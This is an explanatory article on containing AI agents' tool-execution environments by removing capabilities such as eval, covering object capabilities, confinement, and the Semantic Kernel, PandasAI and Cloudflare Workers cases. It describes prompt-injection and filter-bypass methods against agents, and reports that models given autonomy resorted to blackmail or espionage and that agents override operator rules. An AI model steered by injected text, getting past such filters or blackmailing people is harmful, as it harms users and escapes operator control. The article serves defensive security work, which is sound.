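# Removing capabilities to contain AI tool-execution environments

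## Tool-execution environments and what it means to remove a capability

A large language model produces only text, so it relies on other software to act on that text, for example by saving a file or querying a database. The programs that carry out these actions are *tools*. A *tool-execution environment* is the software that runs a model's tool calls or the programs it writes. Coding assistants, data-analysis chatbots and personal agents all contain one.

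Any tool, library, agent or generated program can act against its operator's intent, and one that does is called a *compromised component*. Someone may have planted instructions in a web page that the model reads, a library may contain a flaw, or the model may do something that nobody asked for. One way to limit the damage is *capability removal*, in which the operator takes away an ability, such as opening a file or reading a clock, from all code in the environment, whoever wrote it. A common candidate is `eval`, which in both JavaScript and Python turns text into new code while a program runs. Cloudflare's Code Mode, for example, runs model-written programs on a runtime that has neither `eval` nor a normal clock.

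How well removing `eval` contains an attacker depends mostly on what the attacker can already do. An attacker who can only supply text may need `eval` to get any further, but one whose program is already running has much less use for it. Programming-language researchers understood why well before anyone built an AI agent.

### From a request to the host

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a request through the kind of personal agent that the open-source program OpenClaw made popular. A user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The message reaches the *harness*, the program around the model that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. The harness checks that the sender may talk to the agent, gathers the chat history, stored memories and descriptions of the available tools, and sends all of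 this to the model. The model replies with structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness parses the reply, calls the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

The tool often belongs to a separate program, a *tool server*, which offers tools to a model through a standard such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server may run on the user's computer or on a company's machines. The *host* is the machine or program outside the sandbox that the sandbox should protect.

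Authority changes along this path. The model holds no passwords and opens no files. The harness runs under the user's account, and agents like OpenClaw also keep API keys and the credentials for the user's email, calendar and other services. A tool server that the harness starts on the same computer normally inherits the user's account. A remote server acts under its own operator's account, with any access token the user has given it. If a tool accepts a program as its argument, code written by the model runs with the authority of whichever process executes it. The operator can put that process inside a boundary such as a container or a virtual machine. In V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js, the boundary can also be an *isolate*, a separate instance of the engine's heap that can share a process with other isolates.

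Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, the tools to system calls, and the harness to the kernel, which controls what each program can access. The comparison shows where checks belong, but the harness is a poor match for a kernel. Hardware protects a kernel from the programs it supervises. In all four agents they examined, however, the check on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming messages, so an attacker who took over that code could also reach the check.

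### How a component becomes compromised

*Prompt injection* is text, planted in material a model reads, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Agentic AI Security*, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) distinguish direct injection, in which the agent's user is the attacker, from indirect injection, in which the attacker supplies a document, web page or database entry that the agent consults. In tests they cite, attackers who adapted their text to the defence in place got through eight defences about half the time. They also describe EchoLeak, a mid-2025 exploit against Microsoft Copilot in which a crafted email could make the assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

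Attackers can also get in through packages. A legitimate package may have a flaw, as Microsoft's agent framework Semantic Kernel did when text could end up running as code. Other packages are malicious from the start. OpenClaw users extend their agents with *skills*, which describe how to reach a goal and can include programs. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and Pirch and colleagues report that the scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. Installing a malicious skill can put an attacker's code on the machine without anyone having to trick the model.

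The model can also exceed its instructions without an attacker present. Chhabra and colleagues mention Anthropic's finding that models given a goal and a good deal of autonomy resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage to reach it. They also describe a milder version, in which an unclear request or a long, drifting conversation leads an agent to override its operator's rules. Written rules offer little protection here because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, the security guidance in an agent's instruction files works only through the model, so later text can override it.

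### What the word "capability" covers

The word "capability" has several meanings in this field, and arguments about removal go wrong when they confuse these meanings. Capability removal concerns *runtime capabilities*, which are things code can do because the runtime provides them, such as opening a file, reading a clock or creating new code. A model's capabilities are what it can work out or write, so deleting `eval` from a runtime doesn't make the model worse at programming.

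An *object capability*, by contrast, is an unforgeable reference that carries the right to use one particular thing. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may have access to the object it names. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, applies the idea to programming languages. In his model, an object can affect another only by sending it a message, which requires holding a reference to it. An object can obtain that reference by creating the other object, by having its own creator build the reference into it, or by receiving the reference from a third object that holds references to both. Code with no reference to the network therefore cannot reach it, even if no rule forbids access.

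This design itself requires removing some language features. C++ lets a program forge a reference by converting a number into a pointer, so a language built on object capabilities has to forbid that conversion. It also has to forbid shared global variables through which objects could pass references unseen. These removals take away ways to get access without being given it. Removing `eval` is different, because code can create new code without gaining access to anything.

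*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that capability systems can confine a program and revoke a right once granted, both of which critics used to deny. Miller's thesis gives the standard construction for revocation. Instead of giving Bob a reference to Carol, the owner gives him a small forwarding object that relays his messages to her until the owner switches it off.

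### Least privilege and ambient authority

Most software works differently from Miller's model. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of the card game Solitaire. It needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game, yet on an ordinary operating system it can read all of its user's email and send it anywhere. *Ambient authority* is power that code has merely because of where it runs, without anyone having granted it. The harness and the local tool server described above both have it.

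Miller compares two Unix commands that can copy a file to show why some programs need broad authority. The program `cp` receives two file names as text, so it must already have the right to open any file the user might name. The program `cat`, with its input and output redirected, receives two files that the command shell has already opened, and needs no other access to the file system. In practice both run with all of the user's authority, but only `cp` has to. A tool that accepts a file path from a model likewise needs the right to open any file the model might name.

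Solitaire violates the principle of *least privilege*. In *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder ask that every program and user operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. This also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects that a privilege was misused. Miller and Shapiro find the wording ambiguous. They use *permission* for what a program may do directly, while *authority* includes what it can bring about through others. If Alice may read the password file and sends Bob copies, Bob has authority over its contents but no permission to open it. Both definitions were informal until *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal ones. The difference matters for agents because a tool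 without network access can still reach the network if it can get another tool to send its data.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) had already described such routes. In Lampson's example, a customer runs somebody else's program, the service, on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to its owner. The service could write to a file that the owner can read, or send a message to another process. It could also encode information in the bill for its work or in the pattern of files it locks and releases, or vary its load on the machine so that another program detects the change in speed. None of these requires the service to create new code. Removing the clock makes the last route harder to use, since a program that cannot measure time has trouble detecting changes in speed.

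Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program. He judges this impractical and replaces it with transitivity, the rule that any program the confined program calls must either have the customer's trust or be confined too. An agent's sandbox that can call a tool server on the host satisfies this rule only if the server deserves that trust.

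Saltzer and Schroeder also advise basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. Today that usually means an *allowlist*, a list of what code may do, with everything else refused. A mistake in an allowlist tends to block something legitimate, and users complain, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing. Deleting a few dangerous functions from a large runtime is exclusion, so it is safe only if the list of deleted functions is complete.

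PandasAI is a library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the library filtered generated code for dangerous operations before running it. The filter trusted certain other libraries, but generated code could reach dangerous functions through modules those libraries had imported. An outside researcher publicly reported an initial issue in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. That November, five days after the maintainers confirmed that their fixes covered NVIDIA's first demonstration, NVIDIA sent a new one that bypassed the fixes. The maintainers later offered an extension that runs the code in a container. The filter had poor *durability*, the degree to which a restriction keeps its effect as attackers, software and users' demands change.

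### Ways of turning data into code

*Dynamic code generation* means turning data into executable code while a program runs. Its forms differ in the input they accept and what the resulting code can access.

| Form | What goes in | What the new code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| `eval` in JavaScript | program text | global names and, when called directly, the caller's own variables |
| `Function` constructor in JavaScript | text of a function's parameters and body | global names |
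| `eval` and `exec` in Python | text of an expression (`eval`) or of whole statements (`exec`) | the caller's names, unless the caller supplies others |
| compiling WebAssembly, a compact binary code format | bytes | its own memory and the functions the caller passes in |
| just-in-time (JIT) compiler | frequently used parts of a running program | whatever that program could already reach |

Removing one means of dynamic code generation leaves the others in place. A JavaScript runtime that drops `eval` but keeps the `Function` constructor can still turn text into code. At the operating system level, Unix `exec` starts a program from a file, and Miller lists it with `eval` as an example of what he calls a *loader*. A tool that can write a file and then launch it can therefore generate code dynamically, whatever the language runtime forbids. The JIT compiler is different because programs do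 not call it. The runtime uses it to write machine code into memory so that existing programs run faster. Switching off V8's JIT compiler makes JavaScript slower but does not change what it can do.

Miller's loader takes two inputs, the code and a list of the references that the new code will start with. If the new code receives nothing beyond that list, the loader satisfies *loader isolation*, and a program can use it to run code that it does not trust. Many real loaders fail this test because of what he calls magic names, which the runtime connects to some source of authority whether or not the caller wants it to. Java's loader is one of his examples, because the caller cannot override certain system classes, some of which confer authority. JavaScript's `eval` also fails, because the code it runs always has access to the global names. WebAssembly comes much closer to passing. Much of the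 danger in `eval` thus comes from the authority that the new code receives automatically, which a designer can address separately from the ability to run new code.

### The interpreter argument

An attacker who controls only data, such as an email, a spreadsheet row or a question in a chat window, needs some step in the operator's software that treats the data as instructions. If that step is a call to `eval`, removing `eval` blocks it in every library in the environment, including those nobody has audited. This is useful, but it blocks only that step. Template engines, formula languages and routines that restore saved objects can also turn data into instructions, often without calling `eval`.

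PandasAI users typed questions in English, a model turned them into Python, and the library ran the Python. Running model-written code was the dangerous step, but it was also the service the library provided. The same is true of any environment built to run such code, so the operator cannot remove the step without removing the service. Loading the code from outside the environment and forbidding `eval` inside it does not remove the danger. By the time the restriction applies, code from a successful prompt injection, a malicious package, or a model that exceeded its instructions is already inside.

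Removing `eval` changes little for an attacker whose code already runs, because that code can include its own interpreter. Miller makes the general argument in his thesis. He distinguishes between creating new objects from code already in the program and creating them from code that arrives as data. He shows that a language offering only the first can still provide the second, because a programmer can write an interpreter in it. A harmless interpreter fits in five lines of Python.

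```python
def run(program, tools, value):
    for name, argument in program:
        operation = tools[name]
        value = operation(value, argument)
    return value
```

Suppose `tools` is a table with two entries, `add` and `multiply`, that point to ordinary arithmetic functions. Given the program `[["add", 2], ["multiply", 10]]` and a starting value of 3, the five-line interpreter returns 50. The program is a list of words and numbers. It could arrive over a network an hour after the interpreter started, and a different list would make the interpreter do something else. Python never creates new code during this process. With perhaps a few dozen more lines to support jumps, conditions and some storage, the interpreter could run lists that express any computation Python can.

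The list can affect only what the functions in `tools` let it affect. If the table holds only two arithmetic functions, no list can open a file. If the surrounding code can open files and adds a function for doing so to the table, the list can open them too. Neither adding an interpreter nor banning `eval` changes which files, networks and secrets are reachable.

Miller concludes that what a built-in loader creates must never be able to do more than the same code could do under such an interpreter. The reason he gives for building loaders in is efficiency. Speed has some value to an attacker too, and a carried interpreter runs more slowly than native code. It also takes up space, and a reviewer may wonder why a date-formatting package contains one. Without `eval`, the attacker has to write more than a short, innocent-looking program that fetches its real instructions later. This makes an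 attack harder, though probably not much harder for anyone who can copy an existing interpreter.

The argument also assumes that the runtime enforces its own rules. An attacker who finds a memory flaw in the JavaScript engine can bypass them, and JIT compilers are complicated enough to be a regular source of such flaws. Disabling a JIT compiler, or refusing to compile WebAssembly, leaves less code to attack. This is a sound reason to remove these capabilities, even if the attacker can already run code. However, removing them only makes the environment harder to escape and doesn't restrict any access the operator has deliberately allowed.

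Agents raise another difficulty, because the harness is itself an interpreter. In the loop that Pirch and colleagues describe, the harness takes a tool name and arguments from the model's output, looks up the tool and calls it, much as the five lines above do with their list. A harness with no `eval`, no WebAssembly and no JIT compiler would still carry out instructions that reached it as text. EchoLeak depended on the access Copilot already had. An attacker who steers an agent through its ordinary tool calls can do whatever its tools allow.

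## Semantic Kernel: when text becomes code

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building AI agents, with versions for Python and .NET. In February 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in it. Either could let an attacker who had planted text in an agent's input run programs on the agent's host machine. The first depended on a call to `eval`. The second used an ordinary function for downloading files, so removing `eval` would have stopped only the first.

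### A hotel search that ran Python

The first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, was in the Python version's in-memory vector store. A vector store keeps each record with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a program can find the records most similar to a question. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated the flaw with a small hotel-search agent. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search tool with "Paris" as the city. The tool first discards every record with a different city, then ranks the rest by similarity.

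To discard the records, the tool wrote a short Python function as text, inserted the city between quotation marks and passed the result to `eval`. It did not check the city for quotation marks, so a value with one in the right place ended the quotation early, and Python treated whatever followed as code. Web developers have long known the same mistake from database queries. The attacker here controlled only text, and removing `eval` helps most in that situation.

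Semantic Kernel's developers had put three protections around `eval`. The text had to be a single function expression, called a lambda in Python, which ruled out import statements. It could not contain any name from a list of dangerous ones. The developers also made Python's built-in functions, including the one for opening files, unavailable when the text ran. Microsoft's researchers got past all three protections with one expression. It was a valid lambda, and the dangerous names it used were not on the list. It did not need the built-in functions because Python links every value to its class and classes to one another, and some of those links lead to functions that start programs. In the demonstration, a single prompt opened the Windows calculator on the agent's machine.

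In its March advisory, Microsoft (2026) gave the flaw a severity score of 9.9 out of 10 but judged exploitation unlikely and reported no attacks. The advisory also covers attacks through applications that let users submit their own filter text. The flaw may have exposed few production systems, since Microsoft's documentation describes the in-memory store as useful for prototypes and fast in-memory work.

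### What Microsoft changed

According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), the flaw affects every version of the Python package before 1.39.4, which Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* dates to 10 February. Microsoft's blog post lists four layers in the repair:

- an allowlist of the kinds of expression a filter may contain, such as comparisons and arithmetic
- an allowlist of the functions it may call
- a list of forbidden attributes, including those that lead from a value to its class
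- a rule that the only bare name in a filter may be the record under test

Other accounts describe a narrower code change. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links to a change that blocks dangerous attribute names, and Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030*, which analyses that change, mentions only the list of forbidden attributes. The other layers may have come from separate changes. Whether they are present matters because a list of forbidden attributes can fail in the same way as the old list of forbidden names.

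In a copy of the source code from April 2026, Microsoft also formats the model's value as a Python literal, which Python reads only as a value, before inserting it into the filter. This corrects the original mistake for agents, but it cannot protect an application that accepts whole filters from its users. Even with all these changes, Semantic Kernel still generates code dynamically, turning the filter text into a Python function once it has passed the checks.

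### The same search without eval

If an operator had deleted `eval` from the agent's Python process before the attack, the search tool would still have built the text containing the attacker's code, but the call to `eval` would have failed and the code would not have run. An ordinary search for hotels in Paris would have failed too.

Other parts of the program might also stop working, because Python's standard library generates code for its own use. Its `namedtuple` function calls `eval`, and its `dataclass` decorator, a common way of declaring records, calls `exec`. An operator who removed `eval` and `exec` would break Microsoft's example programs before they reached a search, because those programs declare their records as dataclasses.

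The search itself is easy to repair because its default filter never needed to generate code at run time. In Microsoft's published source code, the filter only tests whether fields equal the values that the model supplies. A developer can write that test as an ordinary function that takes the city as an argument. Python then compiles the function when the program loads, and the city remains a value whatever characters it contains.

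The operator would lose filters that arrive as text while the program runs, for instance from a user's search form or a configuration file. Text is also a convenient common format for Semantic Kernel, which parses a filter and translates it for whichever vector store the developer has chosen. Without `eval`, the external stores could still use text filters because they have their own query languages, but the in-memory store would need another way to evaluate them.

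### Replacing eval with a narrow parser

A small parser can fill that gap by accepting only a field name, a comparison operator and a fixed value. Ordinary code then makes the comparison, as in this sketch for the hotel search.

```python
import operator

FIELDS = {"city", "price", "stars"}
COMPARISONS = {"==": operator.eq, "<": operator.lt, ">": operator.gt}

def matches(record, field, comparison, value):
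    if field not in FIELDS:
        raise ValueError("unknown field")
    return COMPARISONS[comparison](record[field], value)
```

Given the filter `city == "Paris"`, the parser passes `city`, `==` and `Paris` to the function. If the attacker's text arrives as the value, the function treats it as a city name and finds no matching hotels. If the attacker submits a whole filter, the parser rejects it at the first element that is not part of a comparison.

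Microsoft's allowlists are meant to permit much the same filters, but if a check in front of `eval` lets through something it should have refused, Python can still run it. The function above can only compare fields with values, so a gap in the parser might return the wrong hotels or crash the search, but it would not start a program.

This safety makes the filter language less expressive. Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Python Gets a Major Vector Store Upgrade* (2025) gives an idea of what developers want from such a language. Its longest example selects records in a given category with a score above 0.8, the tag "important" and a confidence between 0.5 and 0.9. A comparisons-only parser could handle this because the range is two comparisons, Python counts `in` as a comparison operator, and Semantic Kernel already combines several filters with "and". Developers would lose "or", "not", arithmetic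 and function calls, such as one that converts a name to lower case before comparing it.

A designer could safely restore "or" and "not", because they only combine the results of other tests. Function calls need more care. A filter language for Go, documented on pkg.go.dev, has its own parser and can call only functions that the surrounding program supplies. Each supplied function adds to what an attacker's filter can do, as a new entry does in the five-line interpreter's table. Microsoft uses a related design in .NET, where *FilterTranslatorBase.cs* provides code that recognises common patterns in a filter, such as a test of whether a collection contains an item.

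The 2025 upgrade also shows why a narrow parser may not stay narrow. Until then, Python developers built filters by calling methods such as `equal_to`, which allowed little beyond simple tests. Microsoft replaced these with lambdas because they were more expressive and worked better with code editors. Anyone who maintains a small parser can expect similar pressure to support a richer language. MITRE's record covers all earlier versions, so it does not show that the upgrade introduced the flaw.

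Even with a narrow parser, an attacker can still choose among legitimate searches. If one store holds several customers' records and the model supplies the customer's name, a prompt injection could make the model supply another customer's name. The application has to set the name itself, using the account of the person who signed in.

### A download function that needed no eval

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, involved the sandbox where Semantic Kernel can run model-written Python. The sandbox is an isolated session in Azure's cloud with its own file system, and helper functions on the host move files in and out. In the .NET version, the download helper was exposed to the model as a tool, which Microsoft's blog post calls an accident. The model could therefore choose where on the host to save a downloaded file, and the helper did not check the location. An attacker who steered the model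 could place a file from the sandbox in a folder whose contents Windows runs automatically.

Files could also leave the host. The upload helper in both the Python and .NET versions accepted any host path, so a prompt injection could copy passwords or keys into the sandbox.

Deleting `eval` from the agent's process would not have stopped the attack, because the download function was compiled code that Semantic Kernel's own developers had written, and it only saved the bytes it received. Deleting `eval` inside the sandbox would not have helped either, because a program there only had to create a file, which Windows later ran like any other program. A narrow parser would also have let the attack through, since the tool call was well formed and the function was designed to take a file path.

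The download function, like the Unix command `cp`, accepted any location as text, so the attacker could write wherever the agent's account could. Microsoft's main fix was to remove the marking that let the model call the function. Developers can still call it from their own code, and for them Microsoft added a check that works out the full path and accepts it only if it is inside a permitted directory. Microsoft also added similar checks for uploads, but developers have to switch them on.

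MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) lists .NET version 1.71.0 as the fixed version. The first public text named 1.70.0, as the copy in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) shows, so anyone who had upgraded based on it needed to check again. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* also lists Python package versions before 1.39.3 as affected.

AutoGen Studio, another Microsoft product, also had a flaw that came from what its agents could reach. They could visit untrusted web pages and connect to a privileged service on their own machine, so a malicious page could reach that service through an agent. Microsoft (2026) fixed the problem during development, before the affected part was published to the Python Package Index. It recommends authenticating, authorising and isolating such services, even when they accept connections only from the same machine.

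### Filters and boundaries

PandasAI, the data-analysis library whose filter NVIDIA bypassed, was harder to secure than the hotel search. Its users could ask for almost any analysis, so the generated code needed much of Python, and a parser for comparisons could not have replaced the generated code. The filter had to identify harmful programs from their text.

The generated code could also change the filter that was supposed to restrict it, because the filter's list of permitted attributes was in the same process. In one of NVIDIA's demonstrations, the code added an entry to that list. The maintainers later added an agent that uses a language model to check whether code is safe, but NVIDIA expects attackers to bypass that as well. The flaw received its public identifier, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025, more than 21 months after the first public report of a problem.

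NVIDIA concludes that execution boundaries "must be enforced structurally, not heuristically". It wants each piece of generated code to run in its own sandbox, so that a successful attack affects only one session or user. This is convincing for PandasAI, because a container still limits the damage from harmful programs that a filter misses.

However, NVIDIA overstates the case when it calls sandboxing "the only reliable boundary". The comparisons-only parser also sets a structural limit, and the hotel search benefits from it without a sandbox. The functions that connect a sandbox to the host can also defeat it. In CVE-2026-25592, the attacker did not have to break the cloud sandbox, but instead steered the model to move the file out with the download function, which the program inside the sandbox could not call.

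Filtering is still useful alongside such boundaries. NVIDIA recommends it as an additional layer that reduces opportunistic attacks, but warns that it will not stop a determined attacker. Filters are much more reliable when they check something narrow. A program can determine exactly whether a path lies inside a permitted directory, which is why Microsoft could use that check in its fix.

A filter may also be the quickest protection available. Developers who could not upgrade immediately could block the second flaw with a function invocation filter that compared the requested path with an allowlist. Microsoft's *What are Filters?* explains that this type of filter runs each time the agent invokes a function. For the first flaw, the official workaround was to stop using the in-memory store in production, which for many applications would mean setting up a separate database.

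How much a filter adds depends on whether the other layers share its weaknesses. The three protections around `eval` in Semantic Kernel all relied on harmful code containing something recognisable (an import statement, a forbidden name or a built-in function), so one expression with none of these bypassed all three. If a container around the same process had failed, it would have been for different reasons. Microsoft also advises operators to watch the host for agent processes that suddenly open command lines or write to startup folders. This monitoring could have detected either attack, although perhaps only after the attacker's program had started.

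## Cloudflare Workers: a runtime without eval or clocks

Deleting `eval` from Semantic Kernel's process would have broken software that already relied on it. Cloudflare avoided much of this problem because it was designing a new runtime and could choose what to leave out. It built the runtime for Workers, a service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's servers around the world. Each program, called a *Worker*, has very little access to `eval`, no clock that advances while it computes, and no threads.

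Cloudflare adopted these restrictions to protect its customers from one another, years before it used the runtime for programs written by language models. It has since restored some ways for developers to create code, under tighter control than `eval` allows. It has never restored the clock, though its own researchers showed that a program could get the time from another source.

### Many customers in one process

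Kenton Varda, the architect of Workers, described the original problem in a 2019 talk, *Fine-Grained Sandboxing with V8 Isolates*. Cloudflare had 10 million customers and wanted to run any customer's program at any of its 165 locations, some of which had perhaps a dozen machines. Each customer's virtual machine would have needed its own operating system. Containers share the operating system's kernel, but each includes its own libraries and often its own language runtime.

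All the isolates in a process share one copy of V8, including its memory manager and JIT compiler, so a customer supplies little more than the program. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds, and Cloudflare can discard it when it is idle.

The drawback is that customers' programs share an operating-system process, so V8 alone has to stop them from reading each other's memory. According to Cloudflare's *Security model*, giving each customer a separate process could easily take ten times as much processor time, because a single core may switch between thousands of customers every second.

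### What the runtime refuses

Cloudflare lists six functions that Workers does not allow "for security reasons". Two are `eval` and `new Function`, and the other four compile WebAssembly from bytes: `WebAssembly.compile`, `compileStreaming`, `instantiateStreaming`, and `instantiate` when the program passes it a buffer. Customers can still upload a WebAssembly module with their JavaScript, so the rule depends on when code arrives, not on its language. Because the list includes the near equivalents of `eval`, an attacker can't use them to get around the ban.

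One reason for the ban, Varda said in his talk, is that it gives Cloudflare a copy of every program that runs on its platform, since customers cannot create code while a program runs. Anyone who attacks V8 through a previously unknown flaw has to upload the attack first. Cloudflare watches for crashes caused by memory errors, which are rare on its servers, and records which program was running during each crash. Its engineers can then read that program and report the flaw to Google, which develops V8. The attacker loses the use of a flaw that Google would have paid at least $15,000 to learn about. Browser makers have no such record, because collecting every script that people's browsers run would violate users' privacy.

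This reason concerns attackers whose code already runs. It has little to do with stopping text from becoming code, and the interpreter argument suggests that the ban should hardly affect these attackers. An attacker could upload an interpreter and send it instructions later as data, so Cloudflare would have a copy of the interpreter but not of the instructions. If the attacker only wanted to misuse access that the Worker already had, that copy would reveal little.

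Attacks on V8 itself are probably harder to hide this way, because many depend on the exact form of the JavaScript that V8 compiles. V8 compiles the interpreter, not the list it reads. An attacker could write the necessary pattern into the interpreter, but Cloudflare could then find it in the upload.

### Why the compiler stays exposed

Even with the ban, V8's JIT compiler still runs on the programs that customers upload. Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* how V8 protects the code that the compiler produces. The compiler typically has its own thread, which needs to write machine code into memory but not run it, while the thread that runs the program needs to run that code but not write it. *Memory protection keys*, a feature of modern processors, let V8 give each thread only the rights it needs.

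This makes it harder to tamper with finished code, but it does not help when the compiler produces the wrong code. Varda's example was a mistake about `Math.expm1`, which calculates *e* to the power of a number and subtracts one. V8's optimiser treated the result as always being an ordinary number or the value "not a number", but the function can also return negative zero, which V8 classes separately. That mistake alone let people break out of V8's sandbox completely.

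An attack of this kind does not need `eval`, because the attacker can upload ordinary JavaScript. Cloudflare's refusal to accept native programs matters more here than the ban on `eval`. V8 chooses all the machine instructions, so a customer cannot directly request the ones that empty the processor's cache or read its most precise timer.

Cloudflare plans for occasional failures in V8. V8's developers publish their fixes, so attackers can study a fix before everyone has installed it. Cloudflare reports that it usually installs fixes in under 24 hours. It also runs each process that holds isolates inside a second sandbox, which has an empty file system and no network connection. The process can communicate only with other local processes, such as a supervisor that fetches Workers' code. The process needs a Worker's encryption key to obtain that Worker's code, and the key arrives with a request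 for the Worker.

An attacker who escapes from V8 would therefore be in a process that has no files or direct network access but holds other customers' programs in memory. To limit the harm, Cloudflare runs several copies of the runtime on each machine and separates customers by how much it trusts them, so a free-plan customer never shares a process with an enterprise customer. Varda, Pai and Gupta acknowledge in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines.

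### Eval during startup

In 2025 Cloudflare relaxed the ban by letting Workers use `eval` and `new Function` while they start. Each Worker has a compatibility date, which determines which runtime changes apply to it. Cloudflare's *Compatibility flags* lists this change as `allow_eval_during_startup`, which is on by default for Workers with a date of 1 June 2025 or later. Developers can restore the full ban with another flag. The entry does not mention compiling WebAssembly from bytes.

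Cloudflare gives no reason for the change, but the most likely one is compatibility with existing JavaScript libraries, many of which build functions from text when they load. For example, some validation libraries turn a description of a data format into a function that checks data against it, which runs faster than a general-purpose checker. Under a full ban, such a library may fail as soon as a Worker imports it, even if it never handles untrusted text. In August and September 2025, Cloudflare also added Node.js modules for web requests and files, which fits the aim of running existing packages.

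Cloudflare describes startup as the stage when the runtime runs a Worker's top-level code, outside any request handler. The Worker then has no request to read and cannot fetch anything from the network, so any text it passes to `eval` must come from the upload or from settings the operator chose.

Allowing `eval` only at startup preserves most of the protection against injected text. A validation library can build its checking function at startup and later apply it to visitors' data, which arrives too late to change the function. If a Worker built its filter the way Semantic Kernel's hotel search did, the call to `eval` would fail because the city arrives with a request, after startup.

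The limit also preserves most of Cloudflare's record. An uploaded program could make review harder by hiding code in an encoded string and unpacking it at startup. But Cloudflare would still have the string and the unpacking instructions, so an investigator could repeat the process.

### Code Mode

Allowing `eval` at startup doesn't help an agent, because the model writes its program only after a user makes a request. In *Code Mode* (September 2025), Cloudflare's Varda and Pai argued that most agents use MCP badly because they have the model call each tool directly. They instead turned the tools into functions in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, and asked the model to write a program that calls them.

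Suppose a user wants a summary of what Alice has said recently in a chat room. With ordinary tool calls, the model might have to read the last thousand messages from everyone. In Code Mode, it writes a few lines of code that fetch the messages and keep only Alice's, and it reads only those. Varda and Pai found that agents could handle more tools, and more complex ones, with Code Mode. They suggest this may be because models have seen an enormous amount of real TypeScript in training but only a small set of contrived tool calls.

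Varda and colleagues at Cloudflare report savings of up to 81% in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but don't describe the test behind the figure. They also describe a server that offers Cloudflare's entire programming interface through two tools, whose descriptions take up fewer than 1,000 tokens. In a later post on Code Mode, Carey notes that Anthropic independently explored the same approach. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) describes Code Mode as the default setting for portals that combine several MCP servers.

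Code Mode lets a hijacked model do more with its existing tools before anyone looks at the results, though it adds no new ones. A program can call a tool a thousand times in a loop, or pass the output of one tool straight to another. A user who approves the program has to predict what it will do, which is harder than judging a single tool call. Varda and colleagues also warn against running the program with `eval` inside the operator's own application, since anyone who can influence the model could then attack that application.

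### One Worker starts another

Cloudflare's *Dynamic Worker Loader* lets one Worker start another from code that it supplies as text. Cloudflare announced it as an experiment together with Code Mode and opened it to all paying customers as a beta in March 2026. The operator gives the loader to a particular Worker as an object, which makes it an object capability for creating programs. The Worker that receives it is the parent, and the Workers it starts cannot start others unless the parent gives them a loader too.

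In the following example, a harness running as a Worker has asked a model for a program that finds Alice's meetings.

```javascript
const worker = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-03-01",
  mainModule: "task.js",
  modules: { "task.js": generatedCode },
  env: { CALENDAR: calendarReader },
  globalOutbound: null,
});

const meetings = await worker.getEntrypoint().findMeetings("Alice");
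```

The `modules` entry contains the program as text, and `mainModule` names the file the runtime starts with. The runtime creates a new isolate for the program instead of adding the code to the parent's isolate. The generated code therefore cannot access the parent's variables, as it could if the parent had called `eval` directly.

The `env` entry lists the objects that the new Worker can use. Here the only one is `calendarReader`, which might have a single method for listing meetings. The object itself stays with the parent. The generated program calls the method as it would call a local library. The runtime carries the request to the parent, the parent's code reads the calendar, and the runtime carries the result back.

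The parent Worker can block a new Worker's internet access by setting `globalOutbound` to `null`. Workers normally have a global function for making web requests, `fetch`, which any code can call by name. Miller calls this a magic name. With `fetch` blocked, the calendar reader is the only outside connection the new program receives, so the loader comes close to Miller's loader isolation. The parent must set this explicitly, because a new Worker inherits the parent's network access by default.

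In the last line, the parent calls a function in the generated program and waits for the result. Since the compatibility date is later than June 2025, the new Worker can use `eval` during startup. This makes little difference because the model could already have put any code in the program.

If an attacker has hijacked the model, the program might list every meeting in the calendar or return false results. It might also return text meant to hijack the model again when the harness passes the answer back. The program cannot email the calendar because it has no network connection and no object that sends email. Containment also depends on which objects the parent passes in. If the parent had included one for posting to a public chat room, the program could post the calendar there even with `globalOutbound` set to `null`.

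The loader controls what one Worker can do to another, but it does not set separate permissions for the libraries inside a single Worker. Unless the operator disables environment imports, any module in the parent Worker can import its environment, which includes the loader, so a malicious library there could use the loader too. Restricting libraries within one program requires something like Hardened JavaScript.

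The loader also changes the basis of Cloudflare's record of attacks, which in 2019 was a stored copy of every uploaded program. Generated code reaches the platform only when a parent is about to run it, so nobody can inspect it beforehand. The runtime still receives the full text, and Varda and colleagues mention systems that scan code for malicious patterns and then block it or sandbox it further. They do not say whether Cloudflare keeps a copy of every generated program.

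### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Some generated programs need to use a web service directly, perhaps through a library written for it. For these, the parent can set `globalOutbound` to its own code, which receives every web request the new Worker makes. This code can change a request, block it or answer it without contacting the service.

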